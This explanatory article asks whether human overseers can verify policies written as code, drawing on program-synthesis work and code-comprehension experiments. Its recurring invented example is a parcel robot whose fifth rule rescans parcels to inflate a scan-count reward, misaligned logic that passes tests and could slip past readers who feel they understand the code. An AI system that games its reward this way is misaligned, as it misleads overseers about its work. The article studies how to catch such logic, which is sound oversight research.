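# Measuring whether human overseers can verify a policy written as code

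## What a policy written as code is, and why people expect to be able to check it

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses what to do. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from a score by trial and error, and it fits anything that acts step by step: a player of video games, a warehouse robot, a controller that hands out jobs to the machines in a factory. At each step the agent is in some state, meaning the facts about its situation that bear on what happens next, such as where it stands and how full its battery is. It takes an action. The world moves on to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that its designers chose as a measure of success. A policy gives an action for every state the agent can be in, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

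r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. What the designers want enters this sum only through the reward. If the reward measures something slightly different, training pursues the slightly different thing.

In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network whose rule is spread across a large number of numerical weights. Nobody can tell what the agent will do by looking at the weights. A policy program, usually called a "programmatic policy" in the research literature, is a policy written as source code instead. This is attractive for safety because an overseer, the person who must decide whether a policy may be used, could read the program beforehand and reject it if it would do something unwanted.

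### A short program for a robot on a staircase

Many policy programs use a domain-specific language, a small programming language made for one kind of task. Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, worked with such a language for Karel the Robot, a simulated robot in a grid of cells that teachers use to introduce programming. The language has three kinds of ingredient. Perceptions are yes-or-no questions about the robot's surroundings (is the cell in front clear? is there a marker here?), actions are things like moving, turning and putting down a marker, and control flow is the familiar apparatus of "if", "while" and "repeat". There are five perceptions and five actions in all. One of the tasks, StairClimber, asks the robot to get along a staircase to a marker. Here is the program on which their method settled,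 with the brackets taken out:

```
DEF run
    WHILE not markersPresent
        turnRight
        move
    WHILE rightIsClear
        turnLeft
        move
```

A newcomer can put this into English in a minute. The robot keeps turning right and stepping forward until it stands on a marker. Then it turns left and steps forward for as long as the cell to its right is clear.

It is harder to tell whether the program climbs stairs. On an open floor, four rounds of the first loop take the robot in a square, back to where it started. On a staircase, walls block some of the moves, so the robot's path depends on what `move` does when blocked, which the program's text does not show. The method earned the full reward on this task, so blocked moves must work in a way that lets the robot climb. The second loop, half of the six-line program, appears to do nothing. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, in *Revisiting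 the Assessment of Programmatic Policy Interpretability*, point out that StairClimber ends as soon as the robot reaches a marker, and the second loop cannot begin before then. A reader needs to know the rules of the task to see this.

### Where policy programs come from

People seldom write these programs by hand. The oldest of the three main ways to produce them is to search through the programs that a language allows. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) set out the problem in the form that later work adopted. The designer supplies a language and a "sketch", a grammar that restricts which pieces a program may contain, and the computer looks for the program within the sketch that earns the most reward. Searching directly for high reward worked poorly because a small change to a program can change its reward a great deal. Verma and colleagues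 therefore first trained a neural network on the task and used it to guide the search. In each round, their algorithm considered programs similar in structure to the current one and kept the one whose actions were closest to the network's across a set of recorded situations. It then added situations that arose when the new program was run, because a poor program gets into difficulties that never came up when the network was acting.

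They tried this on a car-racing simulator. The resulting rule for the accelerator is three lines long. It receives readings from 29 sensors but uses only two, the car's position across the track and its engine speed. If the car is within 0.001 of the centre line (in the simulator's units), the rule adjusts the accelerator to bring the engine-speed reading towards 0.44, and otherwise towards 0.40. The programs did not drive as well as the networks, but they could finish a lap, drove more smoothly, and generalised better to tracks that were not used in training.

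Later searches don't use the network. *Scheduling That Speaks* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) generates policies for job-shop scheduling, the problem of ordering jobs on factory machines so that the last one finishes as early as possible. Its method makes random changes to a program's structure, tunes the numbers in each variant, keeps the best performer and repeats the process from that program.

The second route is distillation, which means training a neural network until it does the task well, then fitting a small program that copies its choices. VIPER, a well-known distillation method, produces a decision tree, which is equivalent to nested if-else statements. The copy can perform worse than the original. *DiPRL* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) compared VIPER's trees with the networks they came from. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, both got the maximum score of 500. On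 DoorKey, a grid task with a locked door, the network scored 0.97 and the tree 0.55. On a lunar landing task, the network scored 283 and the tree 164. The tree and the network are different policies, so an overseer's check of the tree protects people only if the tree is what runs.

The same paper describes a way to train the program itself with the gradient methods normally used for neural networks. Training starts with a blend of many possible programs and gradually shifts towards a single one. The paper's CartPole policy is one line long. It multiplies the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity each by its own fixed weight, adds the results and a constant, and pushes the cart left if the total is above zero and right if not.

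In the third route, a language model writes the program. *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization* (Kuang, Rong and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that writes Atari players as Python programs and revises them after seeing how they played. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running on the model gpt-6-astra, was given the source code of each simulated environment and wrote and refined a policy without human help. The programs beat standard model-free reinforcement learning, which learns without a model of its environment, in 15 of 16 online scenarios, and usually needed far less interaction with the environment. On DoorKey, the agent reached an 80% success rate after about 1,800 steps of interaction, while the better of the two reinforcement learning methods needed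 400,000.

Two features of this route matter to anyone who has to check the policy. The agent that writes the program reads source code that includes the reward function, so it knows exactly what earns points. It is also no longer confined to a small language. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) criticizes older methods because they "require carefully designed" languages or templates, which limit what a policy can express. That criticism is fair with respect to performance, but the same limits also restricted what an overseer might have to read. One of the StarCraft policies from Zhang and colleagues has a unit retreat when the nearest visible enemy of a certain type comes within 2.8 map units, and widens that distance to 5.7 when fewer than four steps have passed since the unit's last recorded attack. A reader can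 follow this rule easily but would need to know a good deal about StarCraft to judge whether 5.7 is right.

### Proof by machine and verification by reading

The word "verification" covers two activities that are easily confused. One is formal verification, in which a computer proves that a program has a precisely stated property in every state the statement covers. Software engineers have long had tools for this, which are better suited to programs than to neural networks. Verma and colleagues give formal verification as a main reason for wanting policies written as code, and Trivedi and colleagues list it among the benefits of their own coded policies.

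An overseer verifies a policy by reading its code and deciding whether it does what a statement of the desired behavior requires. A proof covers every case, which a tired reader does not, but it covers only the property that somebody thought to write down, while a reader may notice a problem that nobody had in mind. Evidence that policy programs are well suited to proof is therefore not evidence that people can check them by reading, although papers in this field often make both claims within a sentence or two.

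Sometimes "verification" involves neither a formal proof nor a human overseer. In an appendix on "policy verification" in their scheduling paper, for example, Hu and colleagues correctly say that programs can come with formal guarantees, but then present a scatter plot of 20,000 sampled decisions. Situations that lead to the same choice lie near each other in the plot, which gives a reasonable picture of how the policy behaves.

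### A parcel robot with one bad rule

In an invented example, a robot in a parcel depot is meant to put parcels on shelves. Its designers needed a numerical reward for training, and they chose the number of scans because the robot scans each parcel as it shelves it. Training produced the policy program below. The program runs again at every step, and the first condition that holds determines the action.

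```
if person_near:
    stop
else if battery < 15%:
    charge
else if carrying_parcel and at_shelf:
    put_down_and_scan
else if parcel_waiting:
    fetch_parcel
else if scanner_free:
    scan_last_parcel
else:
    wait
```

Here `fetch_parcel` means collecting a parcel and bringing it to the shelf, and a parcel counts as waiting until it is on the shelf.

All of the six rules except the fifth are ones anyone would want. The fifth makes the robot scan the last parcel again whenever it has no other work and the scanner is free. Suppose 40 parcels arrive in an hour, each takes a minute to deal with, and a scan takes five seconds. The fifth rule then adds 240 scans in the 20 minutes the robot would otherwise be idle. The robot's reward for the hour is 280 instead of 40 for the same amount of shelving, and the depot's records show seven times as many scans as parcels.

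This is misaligned logic, meaning code that runs as written but works toward something other than what the overseer wants. Unlike an ordinary bug, it causes no malfunction to catch. The program is valid, it uses only actions the robot may take, the robot stops for people, and all 40 parcels reach the shelf. It would pass a test that counted shelved parcels, and it would score higher than the intended version on a test that measured reward.

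The position of the rule matters too. Because it is fifth, it applies only when there is nothing else to do. Above the fourth rule it would earn still more, because repeated scanning earns more per minute than fetching, but parcels would pile up on the floor and someone would come and look.

All three routes could produce such a rule. A search that ranks programs by reward will keep the rule once a random change introduces it. If a network has learned to scan twice, a tree trained to copy it will too. A language model given the environment's source code could write the rule, because that code defines the reward as a count of scans.

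Formal verification would help somewhat here. A tool could immediately confirm that the robot stops whenever a person is near, since that condition comes first. It could also refute the statement that the robot never scans the same parcel twice, and identify the state in which it does. But someone has to think of double scanning before the tool can check for it, and an overseer who has thought of it will find the fifth rule without a tool. Overseers still have to read the policy to find problems nobody has thought of.

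### The argument for checking by reading

The case for trusting overseers with this job seldom appears in full. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. Policy programs are readable.
2. People who read readable code understand it.
3. People who understand a program will notice misaligned logic in it.

Therefore overseers can verify policy programs by reading them.

The first premise is the one papers state most often, usually without testing it on people. Verma and colleagues nearly make it true by definition when they write that the language and the sketch "characterize what we consider 'interpretable'". Trivedi and colleagues say that people can more easily trust their programs "since one can simply read and interpret them". Newer work with language models repeats the claim. Kuang and colleagues call their Atari agents "human-readable by design", and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent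 Task Solving* (2025), in a short survey, credits policies in code with an interpretability "absent in neural actors". A program can surely be far easier to read than a neural network's weights, but it may still be too hard to follow for the person who has to approve it.

In the scheduling paper, Hu and colleagues describe their programs as easier for people "to understand, verify, and edit". They support this by printing a policy, explaining one of its conditions, and having a language model summarize the whole, but an appendix leaves studies with human subjects to future work. The printed policy is short, with two conditions and three possible outcomes. Each condition is a weighted sum of five measures of the state of the factory. If all five measures are 0.5, the first sum is 0.235, which is above zero, so the policy gives priority to the job with the most work remaining. If one measure,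 the spread in the lengths of the operations still to be scheduled, rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the first sum drops to −0.133, the second is positive, and the policy favours the job with the fewest operations left. A reader can find this out by doing the arithmetic, but it is not obvious that a policy that requires this should be called "readable".

The same three researchers are more cautious in their other paper. Hu and colleagues say that whether their programs improve interpretability at all still needs to be checked, and they leave that to future work too. They also warn that people may trust a policy too much "because its syntax is readable" when nobody has validated its behaviour.

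Trivedi and colleagues gave three people half an hour to improve each of three underperforming Karel programs. The participants could program but did not know the language or the tasks. With at most three changes to a program they raised its reward by 97% on average, and with at most five by 125%. This is evidence that people can work with such code, though it comes from only three participants. But their screen showed the robot carrying out the current version of the program and the reward it earned, so they could try a change and see whether the reward rose. They were not verifying the program by reading it, and their goal was to raise the reward. Someone improving the parcel robot's program on the same terms, starting without the fifth rule, would succeed by adding that rule.

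Bashir and colleagues, who later ran their own user studies, similarly describe earlier authors as presenting particular programs and saying that they are interpretable. They add that one can also describe a neural network as a program, in a language whose statements add layers and nodes. So a policy isn't readable just because it is written in a programming language, and even within one language some programs will be much harder to read than others. The first premise is better read as a claim about particular programs than about code in general.

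People have argued much less for the other two premises, perhaps because they sound like common sense. The Karel program above gives a small reason to doubt the second, because a reader can understand every word of it and still not know that the second loop does nothing or why the first one works.

The parcel robot shows how the third premise could fail, though it looks the safest. An overseer might read the fifth rule, say correctly that the robot scans the last parcel again when it is idle, and approve the program because they assume the second scan is meant to check the label. This overseer has understood the code, but to object they would have to ask what the rule is for and compare the answer with what the depot wants and what the robot is rewarded for.

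## Understanding a program and believing that one understands it

The second premise in the argument for checking by reading is that people who read readable code understand it. For more than 40 years, software researchers have measured how well people understand code they read, though the code has rarely been a policy. *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner, 2022) examined 95 code comprehension experiments published between 1979 and 2019 and found that most of the papers never define comprehension. *Source Code Comprehension* (2023) warns that researchers may mean different things by the word without saying so, which makes it hard to tell whether two experiments are comparable.

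### Four measures

Researchers use "comprehension" to refer to at least four different measurements. The table states each as a question about the parcel robot's program. The counts come from *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (Arvan, De Silva and colleagues, 2026), which extended Wyrich and colleagues' survey to March 2026. One experiment can use several measures.

| Measure | Question about the parcel robot | Experiments |
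|---|---|---|
| Rated readability | From 1 to 5, how easy is this program to read? | 13 |
| Claimed understanding | Do you understand what this program makes the robot do? | 2 |
| Correct answers | Nobody is near, the battery is at 60%, the robot is carrying nothing, no parcel is waiting and the scanner is free. What does the robot do? | 80 |
| Time | How many seconds did you need to answer that? | 50 |

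A readability rating is an opinion about the code. An overseer could fairly give the parcel program a 5 for its short lines and plain names and still not know what it does. *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues) gives the example of four tidy lines that look up the cookies for a web address. They look readable, but a developer who has never used the library can't tell whether the lookup might fail or return nothing. The parcel program has the same problem with `scan_last_parcel`. The name is clear, but a reader can't tell from it whether a second scan of the same parcel adds to the depot's count.

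Claimed understanding is readers' own report that they understand a program, which is close to what an overseer provides by signing off on one. It is the rarest of the four in the table, although five experiments asked the related question of how confident participants were in an answer or in their understanding. To find out whether a claim of understanding is true, researchers have to compare it with answers that they can mark.

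Correct answers are the only one of the four measures that can reveal a reader's mistake, and how much they reveal depends on the question. Feitelson (2021), in *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension*, distinguishes interpreting code, which means following its instructions one at a time, from comprehending it, which means being able to explain in abstract terms what it does. The question in the table requires only interpretation. A reader can go down the list of conditions, stop at the fifth and correctly answer that the robot scans the last parcel, without noticing that it will do so 240 times in an ordinary hour.

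Arvan and colleagues tested how well time, a measure of effort, and other measures track the difficulty of code. Five professional engineers ranked eight methods written in the programming language Java by how hard they were to understand, revising their rankings over three rounds as they saw each other's reasons. (A method is a named block of code that does one job.) Then 44 students worked on the same methods, and the researchers compared 14 measures of the students' performance with the engineers' ranking. The time students took to predict a method's output tracked the ranking best, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The students' own ratings of difficulty reached 0.50 and 0.64. Questions about the surface of the code, such as whether a certain name appears in a condition, did not track the ranking at all.

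This is good evidence, if only from eight short methods, that time can show which of two programs is harder to follow. But an overseer's problem concerns one reader and one program, and a fast reader may be wrong. Feitelson describes an experiment in which loops that count down took people slightly longer to read, while loops that start or stop in an unusual place led to more mistakes. The suggested interpretation was that time reflects difficulty and errors reflect surprise. Misaligned logic that looks ordinary is more likely to cause errors than to slow readers down, so measuring time would not reveal the problem.

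### The people who take part

Of the 95 experiments in Wyrich and colleagues' survey, 70 measured whether participants were correct and 27 collected their opinions. The most common tasks were answering questions about the code (33 experiments), predicting its output (26) and summarizing it (22). The median experiment had 34 participants. Participants were all students in 54% of the papers, a mixture of students and professionals in 24%, and all professionals in only 9%.

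Arvan and colleagues found that students' times put the methods in nearly the same order as the engineers did, which is some reassurance that results from students apply to professional programmers. But this finding concerns the difficulty of code, not whether students and professionals are equally good at knowing when they have understood something.

An overseer may also be neither a computer science student nor a programmer. Feitelson distinguishes technical knowledge, such as knowing the programming language, from domain knowledge, meaning what the software is for and how it fits into the work around it. The manager of a parcel depot might have plenty of domain knowledge and little technical knowledge. People like this hardly appear in the literature. Wyrich and colleagues mention one experiment with non-programmers, which presented the questions as crimes for a detective to solve.

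### Sixty-three readers and fifty Java methods

Scalabrino and colleagues' experiment is the most useful one for this question because they measured claimed understanding and correct answers in the same people. They chose 50 methods from ten well-known Java systems, including an email client and a budgeting app, so that the methods differed as much as possible on a large set of code measurements. Each method was between 30 and 70 lines long, not counting comments and blank lines. The 63 participants were 38 bachelor's students, nine master's students, three doctoral students and 13 professional developers.

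Each participant received up to eight of the methods, one at a time, with instructions to read each carefully and understand it fully. They could open the other code that a method used and look things up on the web. When they were ready, they clicked either "I understood the method" or "I cannot understand the method". Clicking the first button hid the code and brought up three questions. These covered the meaning of a name in the method (such as "CMS"), the purpose of a call to another part of the same system, and the purpose of an outside component. Those who clicked the second button got no questions and a score of zero.

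The original paper reports 444 judgements. De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro (2026) reanalysed the data in *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction* and give exact counts for 440. Readers said they understood the method in 304 cases and said they did not in the other 136, which automatically scored zero. Excluding those zeros leaves the following scores for the readers who said they understood.

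| Correct answers out of three | Claims to understand | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 6% |
| 1 | 72 | 24% |
| 2 | 138 | 45% |
| 3 | 77 | 25% |

Of the 304 claims, 227 (about 75%) failed when the test required three right answers, and 89 (about 29%) failed when it required two.

Scalabrino and colleagues also interviewed five experienced developers about four of the methods. Survey participants had spent a long time on one of these methods, and some had still wrongly claimed to understand it. Three of the five developers said they understood it, but when the interviewers asked for a precise description, one of the three realised he did not know why the method contained a loop. Four of the five developers failed to understand another method, which had the worst scores in the survey. One of those four still called it understandable, saying he roughly knew what it did.

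The developer who noticed the loop found the gap in his own understanding as soon as he had to explain the code. The case is small but encouraging, and it suggests that overseers should have to describe what a program does before they approve it.

### How many right answers an overseer needs

Scalabrino and colleagues counted a reader as having understood if at least two of the three answers were right. De Silva and colleagues added a stricter count, which required all three, to separate full from partial understanding. In principle the strict count suits an overseer better, because misaligned logic may occupy a single line. Someone who misreads only the fifth of the parcel robot's six rules scores 83% but approves a program that should have been rejected.

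The strict count depends heavily on the number of questions, which is one reason it doesn't show that overseers who claim to understand a policy program will be wrong 75% of the time. The 304 readers who claimed to understand gave 579 right answers out of 912, or 63%. If each answer independently had a 63% chance of being right, 26% of these readers would get all three right, which is almost exactly what happened. The same readers would have a pass rate of 63% with one question and only about 7% with six.

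The questions are another reason for caution. Scalabrino and colleagues argue that nobody fully understands a method without knowing all three answers, but a reader could surely work out what a method does without knowing what "CMS" stands for. A reader could also get all three right and still misread a condition. Feitelson calls it debatable whether such questions show full understanding. The questions cover names and purposes, but an overseer most needs to know what the program does in each state. The participants also answered from memory, whereas an overseer can keep the code on the screen. On average, readers took a little under two and a half minutes before claiming to understand a method, which is quick for up to 70 lines of code, and a careful overseer would presumably do better.

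The looser count, which allowed one mistake, is harder to explain away. About three in ten claims of understanding still failed, even though participants had been free to say that they did not understand. The experiment did not measure the opposite error, understanding a program while believing that one doesn't, because nobody tested the 136 who gave up. Some of them may have understood more than they thought. For an overseer, that error is usually less harmful, because it leads to a second look at a program or to the loss of a good one.

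Other evidence suggests that readers' judgement of their own understanding is partly reliable. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), people wrote code with either a chatbot or a coding agent, and those who felt they understood their code better also tended to score better on questions about it. This is compatible with Scalabrino and colleagues' counts. If everyone overrates their understanding by a similar amount, the more confident people will still be the ones who understand more. Confidence might then help in choosing between two overseers, but it would not show that either had understood the program.

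How people rate their own understanding also seems to depend on how the question is asked. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes 33 participants who wrote some code themselves and produced some with a language model. When they rated their understanding of the specific code, about half reported no difference between their own code and the generated code. In interviews afterwards, all of them agreed that in general they understand generated code less well than their own.

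A working program does not prove that anyone understands it. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), a study of programmers using the AI assistant GitHub Copilot, one participant's code passed all 13 tests, but they scored 5 out of 13 on understanding. This matters for policies written by a language model, because a person who requests a policy and sees it earn a high reward may feel that they know it well.

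### How comprehension experiments go wrong

*Evidence Profiles for Validity Threats in Program Comprehension Experiments* (2023) found that the weaknesses researchers most often report in their own experiments concern participants' programming experience, the length of the programs and how comprehension was measured. Feitelson's review covers some weaknesses that are easier to overlook, three of which apply directly to a test of overseers.

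If an experiment uses a well-known sorting algorithm, it may measure whether readers remember the algorithm from a textbook instead of whether they understand the code. Changing the algorithm slightly does not solve the problem, because readers who recognize it expect the usual version and may not notice the change. Familiarity can also give away an answer. One experiment tested whether people remembered a name by offering `fill_pathname`, `full_mathname`, `full_pathname` and `full_pathnum`, but only one of these makes sense as a name, so people could pick it without remembering it. Most of the parcel program would be familiar to anyone who has seen a robot controller, since stopping for people and charging a low battery are standard. A reader who skims those rules will probably still answer questions about them correctly and appear to have understood them.

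Code can also mislead readers when the researchers did not intend it to. Feitelson discusses a classic experiment in which participants had to fill in a missing "less than" or "greater than" sign. The code found the smallest of a set of numbers, but the variable holding the result was named `max`. The only clue was that the variable initially held a large number. People who got this wrong may have understood such code in general and simply believed the name. In another experiment, some of the original names in real code turned out to be worse than single letters. Misleading code spoils the result of an experiment on something else, such as the effect of loops. But overseers may face misleading code in their real work, so a test of overseers should deliberately include some and record where it is.

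The third problem arises when people can do the task without understanding the code. Participants tend to do only as much work as the task requires. They can find a syntax error by scanning the text, and they can often fix a crash without knowing what the program is for. Feitelson therefore recommends faults of meaning, such as a call to the wrong helper function. It also matters whether such a fault is something present in the code or something missing from it. A reader can see the parcel robot's fifth rule and question it. If the program had instead lacked its first rule, about stopping for people, none of the remaining lines would look wrong, and a reader would notice the omission only if they already expected a rule about people.

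### What the questions leave out

Arvan and colleagues sorted 111 questions from earlier experiments into categories. These cover the purpose of part of a program, whether one thing in it affects another, what happens when it runs, and how the text is put together ("How many loops are there?"). They labelled five questions "other", and the rest all concern what the code is or does. No category covers whether the code *should* do what it does.

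The tasks show the same gap. In Wyrich and colleagues' survey, one of 95 experiments had participants judge whether code was correct, and Arvan and colleagues' update to 2026 still lists only one. Seven experiments in the survey, and nine in the update, had participants look for a bug. That is closer to an overseer's work, but the code in such tasks usually fails at its evident purpose, whereas the parcel robot's program doesn't obviously fail at anything.

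The gap exists for a good methodological reason. Researchers who want to know whether people can work out what code does have to avoid telling them. Arvan and colleagues, for example, removed the comments describing each method's intended behaviour before showing anyone the code. But an overseer needs such a description to do the job.

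## How nesting and branching affect readers

Programmers have long advised against putting conditions inside conditions, because readers lose track of them. Policy programs consist mostly of conditions, so the advice, if sound, should matter a good deal to overseers. The usual measure of such nesting is depth, the number of conditions or loops that a line of code sits inside.

### The parcel robot's rules written twice

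The parcel robot's program is a flat list. Each action sits directly under one condition or under the final "else", and nothing goes deeper.

```
if person_near: stop
else if battery < 15%: charge
else if carrying_parcel and at_shelf: put_down_and_scan
else if parcel_waiting: fetch_parcel
else if scanner_free: scan_last_parcel
else: wait
```

The same policy can also be written with a depth of five:

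```
if not person_near:
    if battery >= 15%:
        if not (carrying_parcel and at_shelf):
            if not parcel_waiting:
                if scanner_free:
                    scan_last_parcel
                else:
                    wait
            else:
                fetch_parcel
        else:
            put_down_and_scan
    else:
        charge
else:
    stop
```

The two programs choose the same action in every state. Most people would rather read the first. In the second, the rule about stopping for people begins on line 1 and ends on line 16.

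A reader of either version still needs the same five conditions to know when the robot scans its last parcel again: nobody is near, the battery is at 15% or more, the robot is not at the shelf with a parcel, no parcel is waiting, and the scanner is free. (A reader who remembers that a carried parcel counts as waiting can drop the third.) The nested version states all five directly above the action, in the form the reader needs. The flat version states only the last one there, so the reader has to find the other four in earlier rules and negate them. Cyclomatic complexity, a common metric that counts branches, would be the same for both versions because they make the same decisions.

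So the flat list is shorter and tidier, but it leaves the reader just as much to keep in mind.

### Short methods with faults in them

*Influencia del uso de recomendaciones de legibilidad en la facilidad de comprensión* (Lubo Argumedo, 2019), a master's thesis at the National University of Colombia, tested the advice to avoid nesting on 275 people. Most were systems engineering students, and 61 were working as developers. Unlike most researchers who study code comprehension, Lubo Argumedo told participants what the code was supposed to do and asked whether it did, which is close to verification by reading.

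Lubo Argumedo wrote 16 Java methods, four for each of four small problems, such as returning the largest of three numbers or turning an exam mark into a letter grade. For each problem, two methods followed the rule "minimise nesting" and two broke it, and one of each pair contained a logical fault. Another 16 methods tested a second rule, to avoid "do-while" loops, which check their condition at the end instead of the beginning. Each participant saw four methods for each rule, all for different problems.

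Participants could read the problem and the method for as long as they liked, but could not return to them after moving on. They rated the method's readability, answered a multiple-choice question about its behaviour, rated their confidence in their understanding, and said whether it was logically correct.

The table shows how less nesting affected each measure. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual results, which allows comparison between measures on different scales. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if nesting had no effect.

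| Measure | Effect of less nesting (Cohen's d) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Rated readability | +1.10 | below 0.0001 |
| Reading time | −0.48 | below 0.0001 |
| Confidence | +0.45 | below 0.0001 |
| Right answer about behaviour | +0.12 | 0.0495 |
| Right verdict on correctness | +0.07 | 0.26 |

The results give very little support to Lubo Argumedo's suggestion, in the abstract, that less nesting makes people better at finding bugs. The most direct test is the last row, where the difference could easily be chance. An answer is either right or wrong, so its standard deviation cannot be much above 0.5, and a d of 0.07 amounts to at most three or four percentage points. Judging from the p-value, the true d is probably between about −0.05 and 0.19, so a gain of more than ten percentage points is unlikely and there may be no gain.

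The question about behaviour gives slightly more evidence that less nesting helps. Some of its options described faults, for example that the method fails when the three numbers are 1, 1 and 2. On these options, less nesting helped by at most about six percentage points. But the p-value is only just under the usual threshold of 0.05, and a standard correction would lower that threshold to 0.01 because this was one of five tests of the same rule.

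Whether the method was correct mattered far more. Participants gave the right verdict much more often on correct methods than on faulty ones (d = 0.70), which Lubo Argumedo takes to mean that they tended to accept faulty code as correct. This is the more dangerous error for an overseer, and the participants were only checking a few lines of code against a one-sentence description. The faults followed no systematic scheme, so other kinds might have been easier or harder to catch.

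The result for reading time is much firmer, although nesting may not be the only cause. Methods that followed the rule were about six lines shorter on average, and Lubo Argumedo thinks this probably explains why people read them faster.

People who read the flatter methods were clearly more confident but hardly more often right, which should worry anyone relying on overseers. Their extra confidence may have been justified if readers of nested code were too unsure, but the thesis does not compare each person's confidence with their answers. Without that comparison, an overseer's feeling that a flat program is easy to follow is weak evidence that they have checked it properly.

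By contrast, following the do-while rule had no significant effect on time, confidence, ratings or answers. Yet when participants saw two correct solutions side by side, 67% judged the one without the do-while loop more readable, compared with 87% who chose the flatter version for the nesting rule. People can evidently prefer one version of code even when it makes no measurable difference to how well they read it.

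### Indentation and the lines a reader can skip

Nested code is usually indented, with each level starting further to the right. A Java program runs the same without indentation, so researchers can remove it and see how that affects readers.

Morzeck, Hanenberg and colleagues, in *Indentation in Source Code*, tested ten students and ten professional developers. Each participant worked through four warm-up programs and then 12 that counted. All the programs consisted of simple, often nested "if" statements that compared a variable with a number and printed a letter. Each had 48 lines, not counting any lines that held only a closing bracket. Participants had to say what each program printed. If an answer was wrong, the experimenter said so and kept timing.

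The average time was 48 seconds with indentation and 134 seconds without it, even though the program's words were the same.

The proposed explanation is that indentation helps readers skip code that can't run. When an outer condition is false, nothing inside its block runs, so a reader of indented code can skip to the next line at the same level. Without indentation, the reader has to work out where the block ends. To test this, the researchers varied how much code readers could skip.

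| Kind of program | Indented | Unindented |
|---|---|---|
| Outer conditions true, nothing to skip | 60 s | 145 s |
| Mixed | 43 s | 146 s |
| Outer conditions false, much to skip | 39 s | 144 s |

When there is more to skip, the indented times fall but the unindented times barely change, as one would expect if people were reading nearly all of the unindented code. This fits the explanation that indentation helps readers skip code well, although the difference between the mixed and the most skippable programs was not statistically significant. Skipping cannot fully explain the effect, because indentation more than halved the time even when there was nothing to skip.

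Brackets around each block had no significant effect on time overall, although they were also expected to help, particularly in unindented code. Participants still rated the programs with brackets as less demanding.

In an earlier study, *Indentation*, Bauer, Siegmund and colleagues had participants predict the output of four Java programs, indented by zero, two, four or eight spaces per level, while an eye tracker followed their gaze. A software fault spoiled the random ordering for 17 of the 39 people, which left 22 to analyse. Median times ranged from 85 seconds with eight spaces to 98 seconds with two, and the share of right answers ranged from 55% with eight to 77% with four. Neither these differences nor those in difficulty rankings were statistically significant. One measure of eye movement was significant at first, but not in follow-up tests.

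Bauer and colleagues included code with no indentation, and people did about as well with it as with two or four spaces. So the idea that one experiment tested whether code is indented and the other tested by how much doesn't explain why their results differ.

The difference between the programs is a better explanation. Those in the second experiment were 17 lines long and contained only two blocks each, so readers had little to skip and the end of a block was never far away. Readers also had to do calculations, such as going through a list and adding the odd and even numbers separately. If indentation saves a few seconds in a task that takes a minute and a half, and people's times differ by much more than that, 22 participants won't be enough to detect the saving. Bauer and colleagues estimated that they would have needed 304 to detect a small effect reliably, and they suggest that indentation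 might matter with four or five levels of nesting. Morzeck and colleagues deliberately removed everything except the branching from their programs, and they expect the effect to be smaller in real code.

A policy program with deeply nested conditions and simple actions looks more like the programs that Morzeck and colleagues used. It should be indented for its overseer, which any code editor can do automatically. But an overseer judging whether the parcel robot's policy is acceptable can't skip any of the nested version's 16 lines, because some state leads to each one, whereas someone asked only what the robot does when a person is standing beside it can skip 13 of them.

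Neither experiment asked anyone to find a fault, but two older ones summarised by Morzeck and colleagues did. In 1976, Shneiderman and McKay had people locate and repair bugs in a program with or without indentation and found no significant difference. In 2010, Albayrak and Davenport gave 88 first-year students about 100 lines of Java with six faults in its behaviour. Students whose version also had badly indented lines found 25% fewer of these faults, but indentation accounted for only about 5% of the variation in the number of faults found. The published account does not describe the code or the faults. It is reasonable to believe that bad layout hides some faults, but the evidence for this is far weaker than the evidence that it slows readers down.

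### Conditions and loops that produce mistakes

Branching code can be hard to read for reasons other than depth. Ajami, Woodbridge and Feitelson compared several of these reasons in *Syntax, Predicates, Idioms*, using an online game that 220 professional programmers played. Each round showed a few lines of code and a countdown, and the player typed what the code would print.

Most of the snippets checked whether a number fell in any of several ranges, such as 0 to 10, 20 to 30 and 40 to 50. The task stayed the same, but some snippets used one long condition, some used a series of "if" statements and some used a loop. A separate set compared ways of writing the first line of a loop. Each player received 11 to 15 snippets from a pool of 40.

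The table gives some of the comparisons, with the easier form first. The times are for correct answers only and come from the same people on both forms.

| Comparison | Average time | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| "If" statements, then loops | 17.8 s, 40.5 s | 21.3%, 38.7% |
| Flat, then tree-like | 17.4 s, 21.4 s | 11.9%, 25.2% |
| Plain condition, then "none of these" | 24.0 s, 26.7 s | 8.2%, 35.5% |
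| Usual loop limits, then unusual ones | 15.5 s, 15.0 s | 22.5%, 38.5% |
| Counting up, then counting down | 16.2 s, 20.6 s | 22.5%, 34.1% |

Loops were much harder than "if" statements on both measures, perhaps partly because the loops in these snippets required extra work. In one version, the reader had to calculate the ends of each range from the loop's counter, and in the other, they had to look them up in a list.

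The third and fourth rows matter most for an overseer. In the third, the plain condition lists the ranges that count as inside. The alternative lists everything outside them and puts "not" in front of the whole list, so a number passes if none of the items applies. The share of wrong answers was more than four times as high with the negated version. People who answered it correctly took only slightly longer, and that difference could be chance. Two other ways of using "not" produced fewer errors, 16.2% and 18.2%, so the difficulty of negation depends on its form.

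The fourth row shows the same pattern with loops that start or stop one place away from the usual limits, for example by skipping the first item in a list. This result led Feitelson to suggest that errors reflect surprise. People may have mistaken these loops for the usual kind and answered accordingly.

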